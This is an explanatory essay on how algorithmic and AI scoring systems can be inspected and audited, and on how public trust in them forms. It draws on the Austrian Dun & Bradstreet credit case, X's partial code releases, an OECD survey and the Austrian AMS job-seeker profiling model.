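# Inspecting AI systems in use, and how the way they were built and released shapes public trust

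## What does it mean to inspect an AI system, and why does public trust depend on it?

Inspecting an AI system means examining how people built it, how it turns inputs into outputs, or how it behaves on real and invented cases, to get more reliable evidence than the owner's word. The system includes the model and the instructions, data sources, filters, software and human procedures through which an organisation uses it, and a fault in any of these can harm the people the system affects. Regulators, journalists, academics and hired auditors inspect systems that score borrowers, rank job applicants or choose what people see online. Most people affected by these systems never take part in an inspection, but they still come to trust or distrust the systems.

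An Austrian case shows the position such a person is in. A mobile phone operator refused a woman, called CK in the court papers, a contract costing €10 a month because an automated credit assessment rated her a poor risk. The assessment came from a company the operator had chosen, Dun & Bradstreet Austria, and CK had no say in that choice. She complained to the data protection authority, which ordered the company to give her meaningful information about the logic behind the decision. The company challenged the order in court, claiming a trade secret. It had told her the score and said that it gave certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting". Yet the information she received showed a very good credit standing. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Viennese court that later heard her case saw clear signs that the company's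 information did not match the facts.

The Court wrote about automated scoring, not AI, and CK's score may have come from a fixed formula. Whether it came from a formula or an AI system made no difference to her, but it would matter a great deal to anyone who tried to check the score by reading the program.

### What a trained model is, and the two kinds of code behind it

*System transparency*, a lesson published with the open-source machine-learning library PyKale, describes a credit score that anyone can calculate by hand. The formula is y = 200 + 0.5x, where x is weekly income in pounds and y is the score, so someone who earns £800 a week scores 600. Anyone can see from the formula that only income counts, that each extra pound adds half a point, and that a lender who requires a score of 600 will reject everyone earning less than £800.

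A person could choose numbers like the 200 and the 0.5 by hand, but in machine learning a training program sets them. The program takes in records of past cases, such as thousands of borrowers and whether each one repaid, and adjusts the numbers until the outputs fit the records well enough by some chosen measure. The trained model consists of a structure and the final numbers. A model with one input and two numbers is easy to understand. A complex model may contain millions of numbers or more, and although an expert can usually still list the inputs, they cannot see how the model combines them just by reading the numbers.

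A demand to "publish the algorithm" could refer to either of two programs. Hauer, Krafft and Zweig (2023), in *Overview of transparency and inspectability mechanisms to achieve accountability*, distinguish the training code, which computes a model from data, from the scoring code, which contains the finished model and applies it to new people. They argue that neither is enough to understand how the system behaves.

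The training code leaves out most of what determines the resulting model. Developers usually store the parameter settings, and the measures of quality and fairness that guided training, separately from the code. The data are separate too. Changes to any of these can change the model, and with some procedures, so can using the same records in a different order or a different rule for when to stop training. The scoring code does contain the model, but as numbers whose combined effect nobody can work out by reading them.

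For the income formula, though, the scoring code reveals everything. Anyone with the complete scoring code for a complicated model can at least run it, which is much more useful than reading it. Hauer and colleagues conclude that in most cases nobody needs to read either program. An examiner can treat the model as a black box, feed it made-up cases and watch what it decides. They had scoring and ranking systems in mind and set generative AI aside. The difference between training code and model also applies to chatbots, but chatbots are harder to test this way because free text rarely comes with a list of right answers.

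Published code is often incomplete. The social network X has released code for its recommendation system several times, and in *A Code-Level Audit of X*, Bekavac and Mayer (2026) examined the 2025 version, which has about 615,000 lines. They started from the timeline that users see and traced each decision back towards its source. At 13 points they could go no further, because the running code depended on a model, service, list or setting that X had not released. One of these gaps affects how X ranks posts. X predicts how likely the viewer is to like a post, reply to it, repost it and so on, then adds up the predictions with a weight for each. The release contains 30 such weights, all set to 0.0, and X sets the real values elsewhere, so readers of the code can tell that X rewards some mixture of engagement but not which mixture. The release also omits the model that makes the predictions.

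X published another version of its algorithm's code in January 2026. *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026), an article on the technology site Engadget, reports that researchers found the same omissions: X had released the code but not the trained model, the training data or the weightings. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, objected that releases like this create a pretence of openness, since outsiders cannot use them for an audit.

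### Transparency, inspectability, explanation and audit

Hauer and colleagues define a transparency mechanism as the disclosure of any information about a system's development or use that lets outsiders judge, for instance, whether the design was sound and whether the operator uses the system as described. An inspectability mechanism lets a third party explore the system's behaviour and properties, including its training data, test data and learning method. It must allow outsiders to ask their own questions and judge the answers. Both ideas come from Mark Bovens's theory of accountability, in which an actor must explain its conduct to a forum, such as an authority, a campaign group or the public, and the forum may then question the actor and pass judgment. Transparency helps the actor explain its conduct, while inspectability helps the forum question it.

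If a bank announces that its credit model is right nine times in ten, it is being transparent. The model becomes inspectable if the bank also lets a consumer group submit test cases whose outcomes the group already knows, because the group can then choose the tests and count the errors itself. Access alone is not enough for inspection. *Opening the Scope of Openness in AI* (2025) treats inspection as a benefit that access may bring, and notes that access can mean anything from sending queries over the internet to downloading the components.

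CK had received some information about her score, but an expert appointed by the Viennese court thought she should have much more: the personal data used, the mathematical formula, the value assigned to her on each factor, and the intervals within which different data earn the same value. The expert also asked for a list of the scores that the same rule had produced in the six months before and after hers. This list goes beyond ordinary disclosure, because CK could have compared other people's results with her own and detected whether the formula she was given had not really produced her score. It still falls short of full inspectability, since Dun & Bradstreet would have compiled it.

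An explanation tells a person why a system produced a particular output. The Court held that CK had a right to one under the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's data protection law, and that neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be concise and intelligible enough. According to the Court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), it might be enough to tell her how far different personal data would have changed the result.

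The formula was useless to CK as an explanation, but an expert needed it, among other things, to check whether the explanation was true. A person who receives a clear and helpful explanation is badly placed to notice if it is false. The Court dealt with part of this difficulty by requiring a company that believes the information contains trade secrets or other people's data to give it to the supervisory authority or a court, which decides how much the applicant may see.

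An audit is a structured inspection against stated criteria that ends in a finding. Verma, Padh and Thelisson (2025), in *Can AI be Auditable?*, describe it as systematic, independent and evidence-based, and they distinguish auditability from transparency and explainability. An auditor can assess a system that is closed to the public, as long as documents, data trails and logs exist and the auditor may examine them. A company can also publish a great deal without ever being audited. Verma and colleagues add that outsiders tend not to find a firm's internal audits credible, partly because firms rarely share the results.

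Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue in *Frontier AI Auditing* that, for the most capable general-purpose models, transparency alone cannot produce well-calibrated trust. Many of the relevant details are legitimately confidential, and understanding them takes expertise. Outsiders also have reason to doubt companies' assessments of themselves, given the record of self-assessment in other industries. Brundage and colleagues therefore want third parties with secure access to non-public information to verify developers' safety and security claims and measure their practices against standards. Several of the co-authors work for organisations that assess AI models, so they have some stake in the conclusion, but the point about confidentiality holds regardless. Confidentiality was also the central issue in CK's case, which concerned only a phone contract.

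### The production process and the internal workings

An inspector can look at two different things. One is the production process, the steps and decisions that take a system from first request to live use and through later updates. The other is the system's internal workings, the computation that turns an input into an output. *AI in Financial Services* (Ostmann and Dorobantu, 2021), a report for the Alan Turing Institute, makes the same distinction between "process transparency" and "system transparency".

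A refused loan shows why information about a model's input data cannot replace information about its computation, or the reverse. If the lender's records gave the wrong income for the applicant, the model could have calculated correctly and still reached the wrong decision, and only information about the input data would reveal the error. If the income was right but the model penalised the applicant's postcode, the data would look correct and the fault would lie in the computation. PyKale's *Process transparency*, which follows Ostmann and Dorobantu, concludes that a complete understanding of a single decision takes both kinds of information.

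Process and internal workings overlap somewhat. The same lesson lists source code among the facts about process, even though the scoring code contains the computation, which belongs to the internal workings. The division is still useful because the two call for different evidence and skills. Someone who examines the process reads requirements, data records and test reports from each phase of development, and interviews the people responsible. Studying the internal workings requires the model itself and the technical means to analyse it. Testing a system from outside with invented cases requires neither, and shows what the system does but not why.

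### Trust, trustworthiness and warranted trust

Much confusion about "building trust in AI" comes from conflating trust with trustworthiness. *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues, 2021) starts from trust between people, in which A trusts B if A believes that B will act in A's interest and accepts being vulnerable to what B does. Similarly, a person trusts an AI model to keep a particular "contract", such as giving correct answers or not discriminating by race, and accepts the risk that it may not. Trust exists only when something is at risk. Trustworthiness is a property of the model, which is trustworthy with respect to a contract if it is capable of keeping it. A credit model might be trustworthy for accuracy on the whole population but not for fair treatment of a minority within it.

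On this account, people who distrust a system believe that it may act against their interest and so refuse to be vulnerable to it. This is more than a lack of trust, since someone who has never heard of a credit-scoring company neither trusts nor distrusts it.

Trust is warranted when the trustworthiness of the system causes it. Jacovi and colleagues propose testing this by measuring people's trust before and after making the model better or worse. If trust rises or falls with the model's quality, it was at least partly warranted. They give the example of trust based on a polished interface, which fails the test. Good interfaces and good models often go together because both come from large budgets, but a user whose confidence comes from the interface would be just as confident if the model were made much worse.

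Distrust can be misplaced in the same way. A borrower might abandon a lender's application form because the page looks poorly made, even though the scoring model behind it is accurate and would have given them a better rate. Making the model even more accurate would not bring the borrower back. Jacovi and colleagues use the term "disuse" for cases like this, where people rely on a tool less than it deserves.

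Under this definition, trust can be unwarranted even when it turns out well. A user who trusts a system because of its interface may happen to be using an excellent model and never be disappointed. For the same reason, a survey that finds high trust in a system is not evidence that the system is good, or that the respondents have any reason to think so.

### Subject to AI, mostly without using it

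The example of the abandoned application form assumes that the borrower can walk away. Jacovi and colleagues set the same condition for a loan applicant's trust, which applies if the applicant has a choice about the model. CK had no real choice except to do without the contract.

Knowles and Richards (2021) base their account of public trust in *The Sanction of Authority* on the claim that "the general public are not users of AI; they are subject to AI." In the usual models of trust, a person forms a belief about a system, decides whether to accept the risk, and then acts. Members of the public face an obstacle at each step. They lack the expertise to assess even one system, let alone all those they meet, and often do not know that they have met one. They cannot weigh risks that nobody has described to them, and somebody else chooses whether to use the system.

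Mary Louis applied for a flat in Massachusetts in 2021 and learned by email that a "third-party service", which included an algorithm that scored rental applicants, had denied her the tenancy. She led a class action alleging that the algorithm discriminated by race and income. Fortune (2024) reported that a federal judge had approved a settlement in which the company behind it agreed to pay more than $2.2 million and withdraw parts of its screening products. In January 2026 job seekers sued Eightfold, whose hiring tool large employers use to vet candidates. They accuse it of compiling secretive reports on applicants, in breach of the US law that governs credit reports, according to Fortune (2026). Eightfold disputes the claims. Louis could not take her business away from the scoring company, because its customer was the landlord. Knowles and Richards conclude more generally that public distrust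 puts little market pressure on the makers of such systems.

That claim is too sweeping for some uses. Someone who asks a chatbot questions is fully a user, who can check some of the answers and stop using it, but they become a subject again when an employer or insurer runs a model on their file.

People in that position can still have warranted trust, but only through someone else. Jacovi and colleagues argue that an expert's opinion of a model can give non-experts grounds to trust it, though whether to believe the expert is then a question about people rather than machines. Their test of warrant also applies here, so trust based on an auditor's report is warranted only if a worse system would have received a worse report and the public would have heard about it. Personal experience is a poor substitute, because someone whom a system has scored usually sees only their own result. CK knew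 that a company had rated her unfit for a €10 contract, but she could not know how it had rated anyone else, so she could not tell a mistake in her file from a fault in the whole system.

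## How do people come to trust or distrust systems they never examine?

Most people know even less than CK did about the systems that affect them. AI researchers have mostly explained trust in such systems with a model of how colleagues come to trust one another. Knowles and Richards argue that this model does not fit the public, and their own account is closer to how patients trust hospitals.

### Trust between colleagues

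The management scholars Roger Mayer, James Davis and David Schoorman set out a model of trust in 1995. Suppose a manager is deciding whether to let an employee look after an important client. The manager first judges how trustworthy she is from her ability (can she do the work?), her benevolence (does she mean the manager well?) and her integrity (does she consistently keep to her principles?). The manager then decides whether to be vulnerable to what she does and, if so, hands over the client. The result strengthens or weakens the manager's belief about her for next time.

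Ehsan Toreini and colleagues adapted this model to AI in 2020. They argue that making a system fairer, safer, easier to explain and easier to audit makes it more trustworthy, and so fosters trust in it. Knowles and Richards allow that this may describe how an individual comes to trust a particular AI. But they argue that every step fails for the public, only partly because people lack expertise, information and choice.

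People need feedback as well as expertise to form a belief about a system. A manager finds out whether a client was happy, but a rejected rental applicant never learns whether the applicants the algorithm preferred paid their rent. People who do not know an algorithm ranked them have no result to learn from.

The decision step is about risk to oneself, but many worries about AI are not. A tenant with an excellent score may still think landlords should not use such scores at all. Knowles and Richards point out that judging whether AI is good for society differs from judging whether to depend on a colleague for a task.

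The manager can act by keeping the client away from the employee, and this power gives the employee a reason to do well. The public has no such power over a scoring company. Toreini and colleagues accept that people can act as if they trust a system when they don't. Knowles and Richards reply that if people are subject to the system whether or not they trust it, it is unclear why their beliefs should matter.

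It is also odd to ask whether a computer program means well. The question could be about the people who built it, but the public is not much better able to answer that. An email about a "third-party service" gave Mary Louis little basis for judging whether anyone meant well.

### AI as an institution

Nobody can maintain a personal relationship of trust with every bank, airline and hospital they depend on. Sociologists have argued that people instead trust such organisations by assuming that the surrounding system has ways of catching failures. Knowles and Richards apply this to AI. They say the public can only relate to AI as an abstraction, "AI-as-an-institution", meaning the wider arrangements that set rules for the organisations building and using AI and provide the means to enforce them, rather than the organisations themselves. People who trust AI in this sense believe that companies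 work under conditions that lead them to build decent systems and use them responsibly, and they can believe this without having an opinion about any particular company.

In his account of institutions, the sociologist Anthony Giddens distinguished three dimensions of social structure. Signification covers the symbols that carry meaning within an institution, such as the white coat that marks out a doctor. Legitimation covers its norms and values, which become visible when the institution punishes someone for breaking them. Domination is his word for power over things and other people.

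A hospital patient assumes that the person in the white coat is a doctor, that doctors answer to professional rules, and that some body can stop a doctor who breaks them. The patient can assume all this without knowing anything about the doctor's skill, but any of these assumptions can fail. The coat would mean little if anyone could wear it, and the rules would lose their force if doctors broke them and nobody punished them. A regulator needs enough power to act, but Knowles and Richards add that trust is stronger when there are also checks on that power, so that people need not depend on the benevolence of a few officials.

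In 2021, Knowles and Richards thought that AI was weak in three respects. Companies and governments had published many ethical principles with little detail on what following them would involve. Work on a shared language for showing that a system was fair had only begun. Existing laws on discrimination, consumer protection and data protection covered most public concerns in principle, but were hard to enforce, partly because a model can discriminate through data that seem neutral, and people who do not notice discrimination do not sue. The EU has since passed its AI Act, but in Knowles and Richards's account, trust depends on people seeing the rules enforced, which takes longer than passing them.

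One proposed remedy starts with documentation written for outside auditors. Most people could not interpret it, but they would not need to as long as someone with the right skills could examine it and had the authority to act. The remedy also includes something like case law, a collection of past decisions about which AI systems were trustworthy and which were not, so that regulators judge consistently and the norms have a definite meaning.

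Most people don't see an institution's rules and powers, so something has to convey them to the public. Giddens thought this happened at "access points", where people meet the institution's representatives. He adapted the idea of "facework" from the sociologist Erving Goffman, who used the word for the effort to act consistently with the image one claims. Representatives do facework for an institution when they visibly act on its rules. For AI, these representatives include legislators, regulators, and the companies that develop and use it, along with their employees.

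Knowles and Richards give examples of facework that should build trust. A developer can say plainly what its system cannot do, and mention that it keeps documentation for outside auditors to check. Organisations can admit publicly that they stopped using a system they found harmful. A company with a certificate can explain how rigorous the certification was. Conduct that should erode trust includes making grand promises about what AI will do, hiding failures, letting every company certify itself, and giving purely technical reasons for calling a system trustworthy. They also expect public explanations of a model's inner workings to do harm, because these imply that people must do the checking themselves.

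Politicians, companies and journalists can also weaken public trust in AI without meaning to. Knowles and Richards argue that when members of the US Congress questioned Facebook in public, the members showed so little technical knowledge that viewers could hardly trust them to write good laws or punish misconduct. Companies that market AI as magic, and journalists who describe it as thinking, add to a fear that draws on old stories about machines escaping their makers. On this view, people distrust AI mainly because they see no one making sure that it is safe to rely on, and their distrust has little to do with how poorly they understand the models.

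The same event can raise or lower trust. Someone who reads about CK's case may be reassured that an authority and a court took her side, or alarmed that the company fought them. Similarly, an announcement that a regulator has shut down a harmful system may reassure people or alarm them, since they also learn that the system was in use. Knowles and Richards offer a theory but no data on which effect is larger.

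A harder problem for Knowles and Richards is that facework can reassure people even when nothing backs it up. An applicant who sees a certificate on a lender's website cannot tell whether the certifier spent six months on the audit or an afternoon. If the applicant would be just as reassured either way, their trust is unwarranted, like trust based on a polished interface. Knowles and Richards want certificates issued only after a genuine audit, and they argue that having to earn trust makes organisations more trustworthy. That works only if people can tell real enforcement from a display of it, because otherwise a company can save money by buying a cheaper certificate.

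### Trust that nobody notices

Facework describes how people read an institution when they are paying attention, but often they are not. The philosopher Annette Baier, in *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), compared trust to the air, which people notice "only when it becomes scarce or polluted". She also wrote that "we can still rely where we no longer trust", and gave the example of food. People used to buy it without suspecting that anyone had deliberately poisoned it. Once they had reason to suspect this, they still had to buy food, but did so anxiously.

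Baier takes trust to mean relying on someone's good will. Kant's neighbours, who used his regular habits as a clock, merely relied on him. If he had slept in one day, they might have been disappointed, but he would not have betrayed them.

By this standard, the enforcement that Knowles and Richards call for would not by itself lead people to trust AI companies. Baier does not count it as trust when shoppers rely on other people's fear of the security guard to keep poison out of the food. A tenant who thinks a scoring company behaves well only because it fears lawsuits likewise relies on the company without trusting it. If the tenant trusts anyone, it is the regulator or the courts.

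C. Thi Nguyen's *Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude* describes a form of trust that does not require good will, so people can trust objects too. To trust something in this sense is to have an attitude of not questioning that it will do its job. Someone with this attitude is disposed to accept that the thing will work and to deflect doubts about whether it will. A novice climber who has read that ropes do not break, but still worries halfway up the wall, relies on the rope without yet trusting it, while an experienced climber trusts the rope and gives it no thought.

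Strong enough reasons can still end unquestioning trust. Another driver once swerved across a country road and hit Nguyen's car head-on. Afterwards, he thought the average driver was as well-meaning as before and relied on other drivers just as much, but he could no longer stop questioning them. He had not realised until then how much he had been trusting them.

Nguyen's account also separates distrust from a lack of trust. People who distrust something actively question it, while people who merely lack trust in it may have no settled attitude and respond to reasons for doubt as they come up. Nguyen's account suits the public's position better than the definition Jacovi and colleagues use, since a tenant can hardly refuse to be vulnerable to a score the landlord has already bought. The tenant can still distrust the score while depending on it, like a walker who has to cross a muddy field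 and tests each step.

In *Familiarity, Confidence, Trust* (2000), the sociologist Niklas Luhmann distinguishes confidence from trust. People have *confidence* when they expect things to go well without considering an alternative, as when they leave home every morning without a weapon. They *trust* when they choose to take a risk they could have avoided, such as leaving a child with a new babysitter. They regret their choice if the babysitter lets them down, but if something they had confidence in fails, they blame something outside themselves.

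In Luhmann's terms, someone who picks a chatbot trusts it, while CK could only have had confidence in the company that scored her. The difference depends partly on how people see their situation, and it can change. Elections turn some political confidence into trust because voters can choose, but that trust becomes mere confidence again when people decide that voting makes no difference. By the same reasoning, giving people a real option to have a person decide instead of an algorithm would turn some of the public's confidence in AI into trust.

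Luhmann thought that people who lack trust hold back, for instance by not investing their money, while people who lack confidence feel alienated because they depend on the system regardless. If he was right, counting lost customers is a poor way to measure public distrust of AI. He also warned that a single symbolic event, such as the discovery that a scientist had falsified data, can make confidence collapse. People who have an opinion about AI in general, but none about particular systems, seem especially exposed to this, because a scandal over one system can damage their confidence in others that had nothing to do with it.

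### Can unexamined trust be reasonable?

Nguyen defends unquestioning trust by pointing to the limits of human attention. Someone who decides in the morning what to cook buys the ingredients in the evening without reconsidering, and relies on memory without checking it. Nobody could get through a long piece of reasoning otherwise. Trusting other people means relying on them in the same way, and he sees no alternative now that there is more knowledge than any one person can master. But a person who trusts in this way takes in other people's mistakes along with their conclusions.

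This shows that people must trust many things unexamined, but not which ones. According to Baier, trust is reasonable if there are good grounds for confidence in the other party's good will, or at least no good grounds for expecting ill will or indifference. She adds that proper trust should survive both parties becoming aware of it. A borrower's calm about automated scoring fails this test if it would end once the borrower learned how the lender uses the scores.

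Simion and Willard-Kyle are more permissive, arguing that people are entitled by default to trust someone to do something, without positive evidence, as long as an operative norm requires it and nothing defeats the entitlement. On this view, CK's legal right to an explanation meant she could reasonably have expected the truth about her score until the mismatch with her credit standing gave her a reason to doubt it. Whether the public is entitled to trust AI systems in general depends largely on what makes a norm operative. If a rule on paper is enough, people may already be entitled to trust many systems. If someone must enforce the rule, the entitlement depends on the enforcement that Knowles and Richards found missing.

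Coliva (2025), in *Hinge trust*, describes a basic trust in people, one's own senses and the surrounding world. This trust comes before any justified belief, and people need it to begin reasoning at all. That may excuse unexamined trust in the ground or in one's eyesight, but it does little to excuse the same trust in tenant-screening software, since people can reason without trusting the software.

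Distrust can be reasonable too. In *Beyond Abstract Compliance*, Amugongo, Asino and Bidwell (2026) draw on African relational ethics to argue that trust is a relationship that grows over time, not something a system acquires by meeting legal and technical standards. They cite work showing that people may rationally distrust AI after experiencing surveillance, discrimination and exclusion, even when a system complies with every principle. Better publicity would be the wrong remedy for such distrust, because it is a fair response to what happened to them.

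Trust can be reasonable but still unwarranted in Jacovi and colleagues' sense. (In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, "warranted" also covers trust that is justified or plausible.) A shopper with no reason to suspect the food is reasonable to buy it, even if the shop's inspections would never catch a poisoner. But if they wouldn't, the shopper's trust is unwarranted, because it would stay the same however dangerous the food became.

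Jacovi and colleagues describe two sources of warranted trust, using a doctor as an example. One patient trusts the doctor because the doctor cites respectable studies for her advice. This trust is "intrinsic", meaning it comes from seeing the reasoning. Another patient trusts the doctor because of her long record of correct diagnoses, or because she trained at a school known for strict examinations. This trust is "extrinsic", meaning it comes from believing the evaluation.

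A person can have intrinsic trust in an AI model only if they understand how it actually reaches its outputs and its reasoning matches their own idea of good reasoning. When a task requires expert knowledge, people without that knowledge have no such idea, so they cannot intrinsically trust even a simple, fully visible model. Other tasks don't require expertise to judge the reasoning. Anyone can object to a model that judges a text by counting its commas, and many people would have views on a lender that considers an applicant's postcode.

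Extrinsic trust requires both a trustworthy model and a trustworthy evaluation. The evaluation might use test cases, records from live use, or an expert's opinion that others accept, and the public will nearly always rely on expert opinion. Jacovi and colleagues list several ways an evaluation based on data can mislead. The cases may not resemble those the model will be used on, conditions may change after the test, or the measure may not capture what people are trusting the model to do. Fairness is especially hard to measure because it has several formal definitions and no solution satisfies them all.

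Passive trust in AI is therefore mostly extrinsic and second-hand, and the available surveys measure only whether people think well of those in charge.

### What people expect of government AI

A large international survey, reported in the OECD's *Trustworthy artificial intelligence in the public sector* (2026), partly tests the institutional account. In 2025 the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, asked people in its member countries how confident they were that government agencies using AI would achieve six things. Respondents answered on a scale from 0 to 10, and the OECD counted 6 or more as confident.

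| Expectation of government AI | Share confident |
|---|---|
| Better-tailored services | 43% |
| Lower costs | 42% |
| Human oversight of critical decisions | 37% |
| Fair and unbiased treatment | 35% |
| Transparency about how and where agencies use AI | 34% |
| Protection of personal information | 32% |

Some 35% of respondents were confident about none of the six, by far the most common result, while 22% were confident about five or six. The OECD calls the 35% "very skeptical", but the label is too strong for some of them. Its definition includes anyone who chose the midpoint or answered "do not know" for every item, so the group mixes people who distrust government AI with people who have no view of it. For each item, about a tenth of respondents answered "do not know", and up to a quarter chose either that or the midpoint.

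The survey's questions were about what agencies might do with AI in the future, so few people can have had a particular system in mind. The survey is therefore a fair measure of attitudes to AI as an institution, but a poor measure of the trust that Baier and Nguyen describe. People tend not to notice that kind of trust, and asking them about it may disturb it.

The gap between efficiency and fairness matches a distinction in the psychology of trust. In *AI, Trust, and Teaming*, Wood (2026) follows research by Bertram Malle and Daniel Ullman in separating performance trust, the belief that someone is capable and reliable, from moral trust, the belief that they are sincere and ethical. More people expect government AI to work well than expect it to treat them properly. Averaging the six answers would hide this difference, as would asking only whether people trust AI.

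The OECD used a regression to study optimism, measured as the number of items, from none to six, about which each person was confident. The regression included trust in the national government and civil service, opinions on many aspects of public governance, knowledge of AI, and personal characteristics. People who thought the government was likely to regulate new technologies appropriately were confident about 0.75 more items than otherwise similar people, the largest difference for any opinion about governance. The next largest was 0.4 items, for thinking that the government balances the interests of different generations. Expecting the government to use personal data only for legitimate purposes was associated with 0.25 more items.

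This is what Knowles and Richards would predict, since they think people trust AI when they believe someone competent is regulating it. But they also say that distrust has little to do with how well people understand AI, and the survey fits that claim less well. People who said they could explain AI to others were confident about 0.74 more items than people who did not know what it was, almost as large a difference as the one for regulation. This does not refute Knowles and Richards, because people who say they can explain AI may not know how a model works, and the comparison group was small, with only 8% of respondents unfamiliar with the term.

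There are also reasons to doubt that the figure for regulation measures the effect of regulation. The question gave artificial intelligence as its example of a new technology, so people who were confident about it had already said something favourable about their government and AI. Influence could also run the other way if people who like the idea of government AI assume that the government will regulate it well. People who expected their country to cut greenhouse gas emissions were confident about 0.39 more items, although emissions policy cannot make a benefits system fairer. The OECD suggests that people may be judging in general whether their government can handle difficult problems. If so, part of the 0.75 may reflect that judgement.

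People who trust their government tend to be more optimistic about its use of AI, but countries where more people trust public institutions are not necessarily more optimistic, which complicates the institutional account. Both can be true because other differences between countries can also affect optimism. Suppose that in country A, people who trust the government are confident about 2.5 of the six items on average, and people who do not are confident about 1.5. In country B, the averages are 3.2 and 2.2. People who trust the government are one point more optimistic in both countries. But if 60% of people trust the government in A and only 30% in B, the national averages are 2.1 in A and 2.5 in B, so the country with more trust is less optimistic. The OECD suggests that countries may differ in their experience of digital services and in their attitudes to new technology.

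National differences in confidence in government use of AI may follow confidence in regulation more closely than general trust. More than 40% of people in Estonia, Ireland, Latvia and the Slovak Republic had little confidence in their government's use of AI, and all four are among the countries with the least confidence in how their government regulates new technology. People in Korea and Switzerland have high confidence in both. This fits Knowles and Richards's view that the rules for AI matter more than general faith in the state. But the OECD names these countries because they are extreme cases, and six countries are too few to establish a pattern.

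The regression does not settle the matter either, because it includes a term for each country and so in effect compares people with others in the same country, who live under the same national laws and regulators. The 0.75 therefore reflects differences in what people think of nearly the same regulation. It cannot show whether better regulation would make people more optimistic, which must be true for Knowles and Richards's account to hold. Following countries over time would be more informative. In Korea, the share of people who expected good regulation of new technology rose by 12 percentage points between 2023 and 2025, but the OECD first asked its question about government AI in 2025, so there is no earlier figure to show whether optimism about AI also rose.

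## What does the record of a system's making show that the finished system does not?

The record of a system's making can show why people wanted it and what its makers decided against, which tests of the finished system cannot. This record can include official letters and inquiries as well as the developer's own documents.

A system for scoring job seekers in Austria left an unusually full record, largely because so many people asked questions about it. In October 2018 the country's public employment service, the Arbeitsmarktservice (AMS), announced plans to sort unemployed people into three groups by their chances of finding work, and to concentrate its spending on the middle group. In *Algorithmic Profiling of Job Seekers in Austria*, Allhutter, Cech and colleagues (2020) reconstructed the system from eight documents, including two papers by Synthesis Forschung, the company that built it;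 a report by the Court of Auditors; and the AMS's answers to an official who handles equal-treatment complaints.

### Eight phases from first request to live use

Hauer and colleagues divide the making of a scoring system into eight phases and list what its makers or operator could disclose at each one.

| Phase | What they can disclose | What an outsider can check with it | What can stay hidden |
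|---|---|---|---|
| A. Requirements | Intended uses, requirements documents, overall goal | Whether the present use matches the intended one, and whether anyone set a quality threshold | Options that nobody wrote down |
| B. Data collection | How, when and what data people collected, and how they measured vague ideas | Whether the data are out of date, or merely the easiest to get | What collectors did by hand, unless someone watched |
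| C. Training data | Labels, chosen variables, cleaning steps, summary statistics | Whether the labels are believable and some groups are scarce | The individual records |
| D. Method | Learning procedure, software, settings | Whether the method suits the data | How the trained model combines its inputs |
| E. Training | Split between training and test data, order of the data | Whether the training gives the same model again, if the outsider also has the data | Details the developer treats as trade secrets |
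| F. Quality tests | Results and test conditions | Whether errors stay within the limits set in phase A | Errors that nobody measured |
| G. Use | Rules for staff, ways to object | Whether the rules are adequate, and whether staff follow them | Staff habits, unless someone observes them |
| H. Evaluation in use | Method and results of the evaluation | Whether the system achieves its goal | Effects that the evaluators did not look for |

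The full list has 15 kinds of disclosure and three kinds of inspection. An inspector can get access to the data, run the system on chosen cases, or study its outputs in live use. None of these inspections covers phase A, and Hauer and colleagues know of no way to inspect the requirements. Anyone who wants to judge a system's goal therefore has to rely on what people wrote down or are willing to say.

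They rate the cost of all 15 disclosures as low but warn that publishing the goal or the requirements can cost more. They rate the cost of access to the data as medium, and of both kinds of access to outputs as high, because the operator has to protect personal data and trade secrets and stop people from learning to game the system.

These rough estimates cover only publishing itself. Hauer and colleagues leave out the work of producing something worth publishing, such as a thorough test report, which they say usually takes a lot of effort. They also note that people often cannot document an old dataset afterwards. Disclosure is therefore easy mainly for organisations that kept good records anyway.

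### The goal and the definition of success

The Court of Auditors described the Austrian system in 2017 as a project to increase efficiency. The number of job seekers was rising, but the AMS's budget was not. By February 2019, the ministry responsible for the AMS expected savings in staff and money. Allhutter and colleagues conclude that the system's purpose had changed from stretching the budget to cutting it.

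The AMS planned to spend less on people with the best chances and on people with the worst, saying that in its experience expensive programmes did little for either group. Testing the system could show who landed in which group but not this reason, which matters more than the accuracy of the scores. If the AMS was wrong about the people with the worst chances, the system would deny them useful help even if every forecast were correct. The Austrian Ombudsman Board raised the related objection that if forecasts of poor chances kept coming true, the AMS's support had not improved those people's chances.

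The developers also had to decide what counted as finding work. *Das AMS-Arbeitsmarktchancen-Modell* (Holl, Kernbeiß and Wagner-Pinter, 2018), Synthesis's description of its method, gives two definitions agreed with the AMS. Short-term success means at least 90 days of unsubsidised employment within seven months, and long-term success means at least 180 days within 24 months. Job seekers with a chance of short-term success above 66% go into the top group, those with a chance of long-term success below 25% go into the bottom group, and everyone else goes into the middle group.

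Someone who works for 89 days counts as a failure, regardless of pay. The developers apparently considered at least one other definition, since they number these two 1 and 3. Allhutter and colleagues found no explanation of why the AMS chose these periods, and the Ombudsman Board also criticised the lack of one.

### The variables, and what the published equation leaves out

Holl and colleagues published the complete equation for a person's short-term chance of employment at the start of a spell of unemployment. Each characteristic adds or subtracts points, and a standard formula turns the total into a probability. The starting point is a man under 30 with Austrian citizenship, no education beyond compulsory school and steady past work in services, living in a district with a favourable job market. He has 0.10 points, which gives a 52% chance.

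An otherwise identical woman loses 0.14 points, which lowers her chance to 49%. If she has care duties, she loses another 0.15 and drops to 45%. A man with care duties stays at 52%, because the model counts them only for women. The AMS's president defended this by saying that care duties had little observed effect on men's job prospects. More generally, the AMS argued that the model reflected the "harsh reality" of the labour market.

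The equation caused a public outcry, but the effect of the lost points on a woman depended on the rest of her score. Suppose that the man and the woman without care duties had each registered as unemployed once before, in the previous four years, which adds 0.65 points in this model. His chance rises to 68%, which puts him in the top group, and hers rises to 65%, which leaves her in the middle group, so she would get more help than he would.

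Losing points does harm at the other end of the scale, where it could move someone into the bottom group. That group depends on the long-term chance, and Holl and colleagues published no equation for it, so nobody could work out the size of the effect for women from the published equation. The system had 96 models, one for each combination of two definitions of success, four populations of job seekers and 12 points in a spell of unemployment. Allhutter and colleagues expected disadvantaged groups to end up in the bottom group more often, and the AMS said that a high proportion of refugees did.

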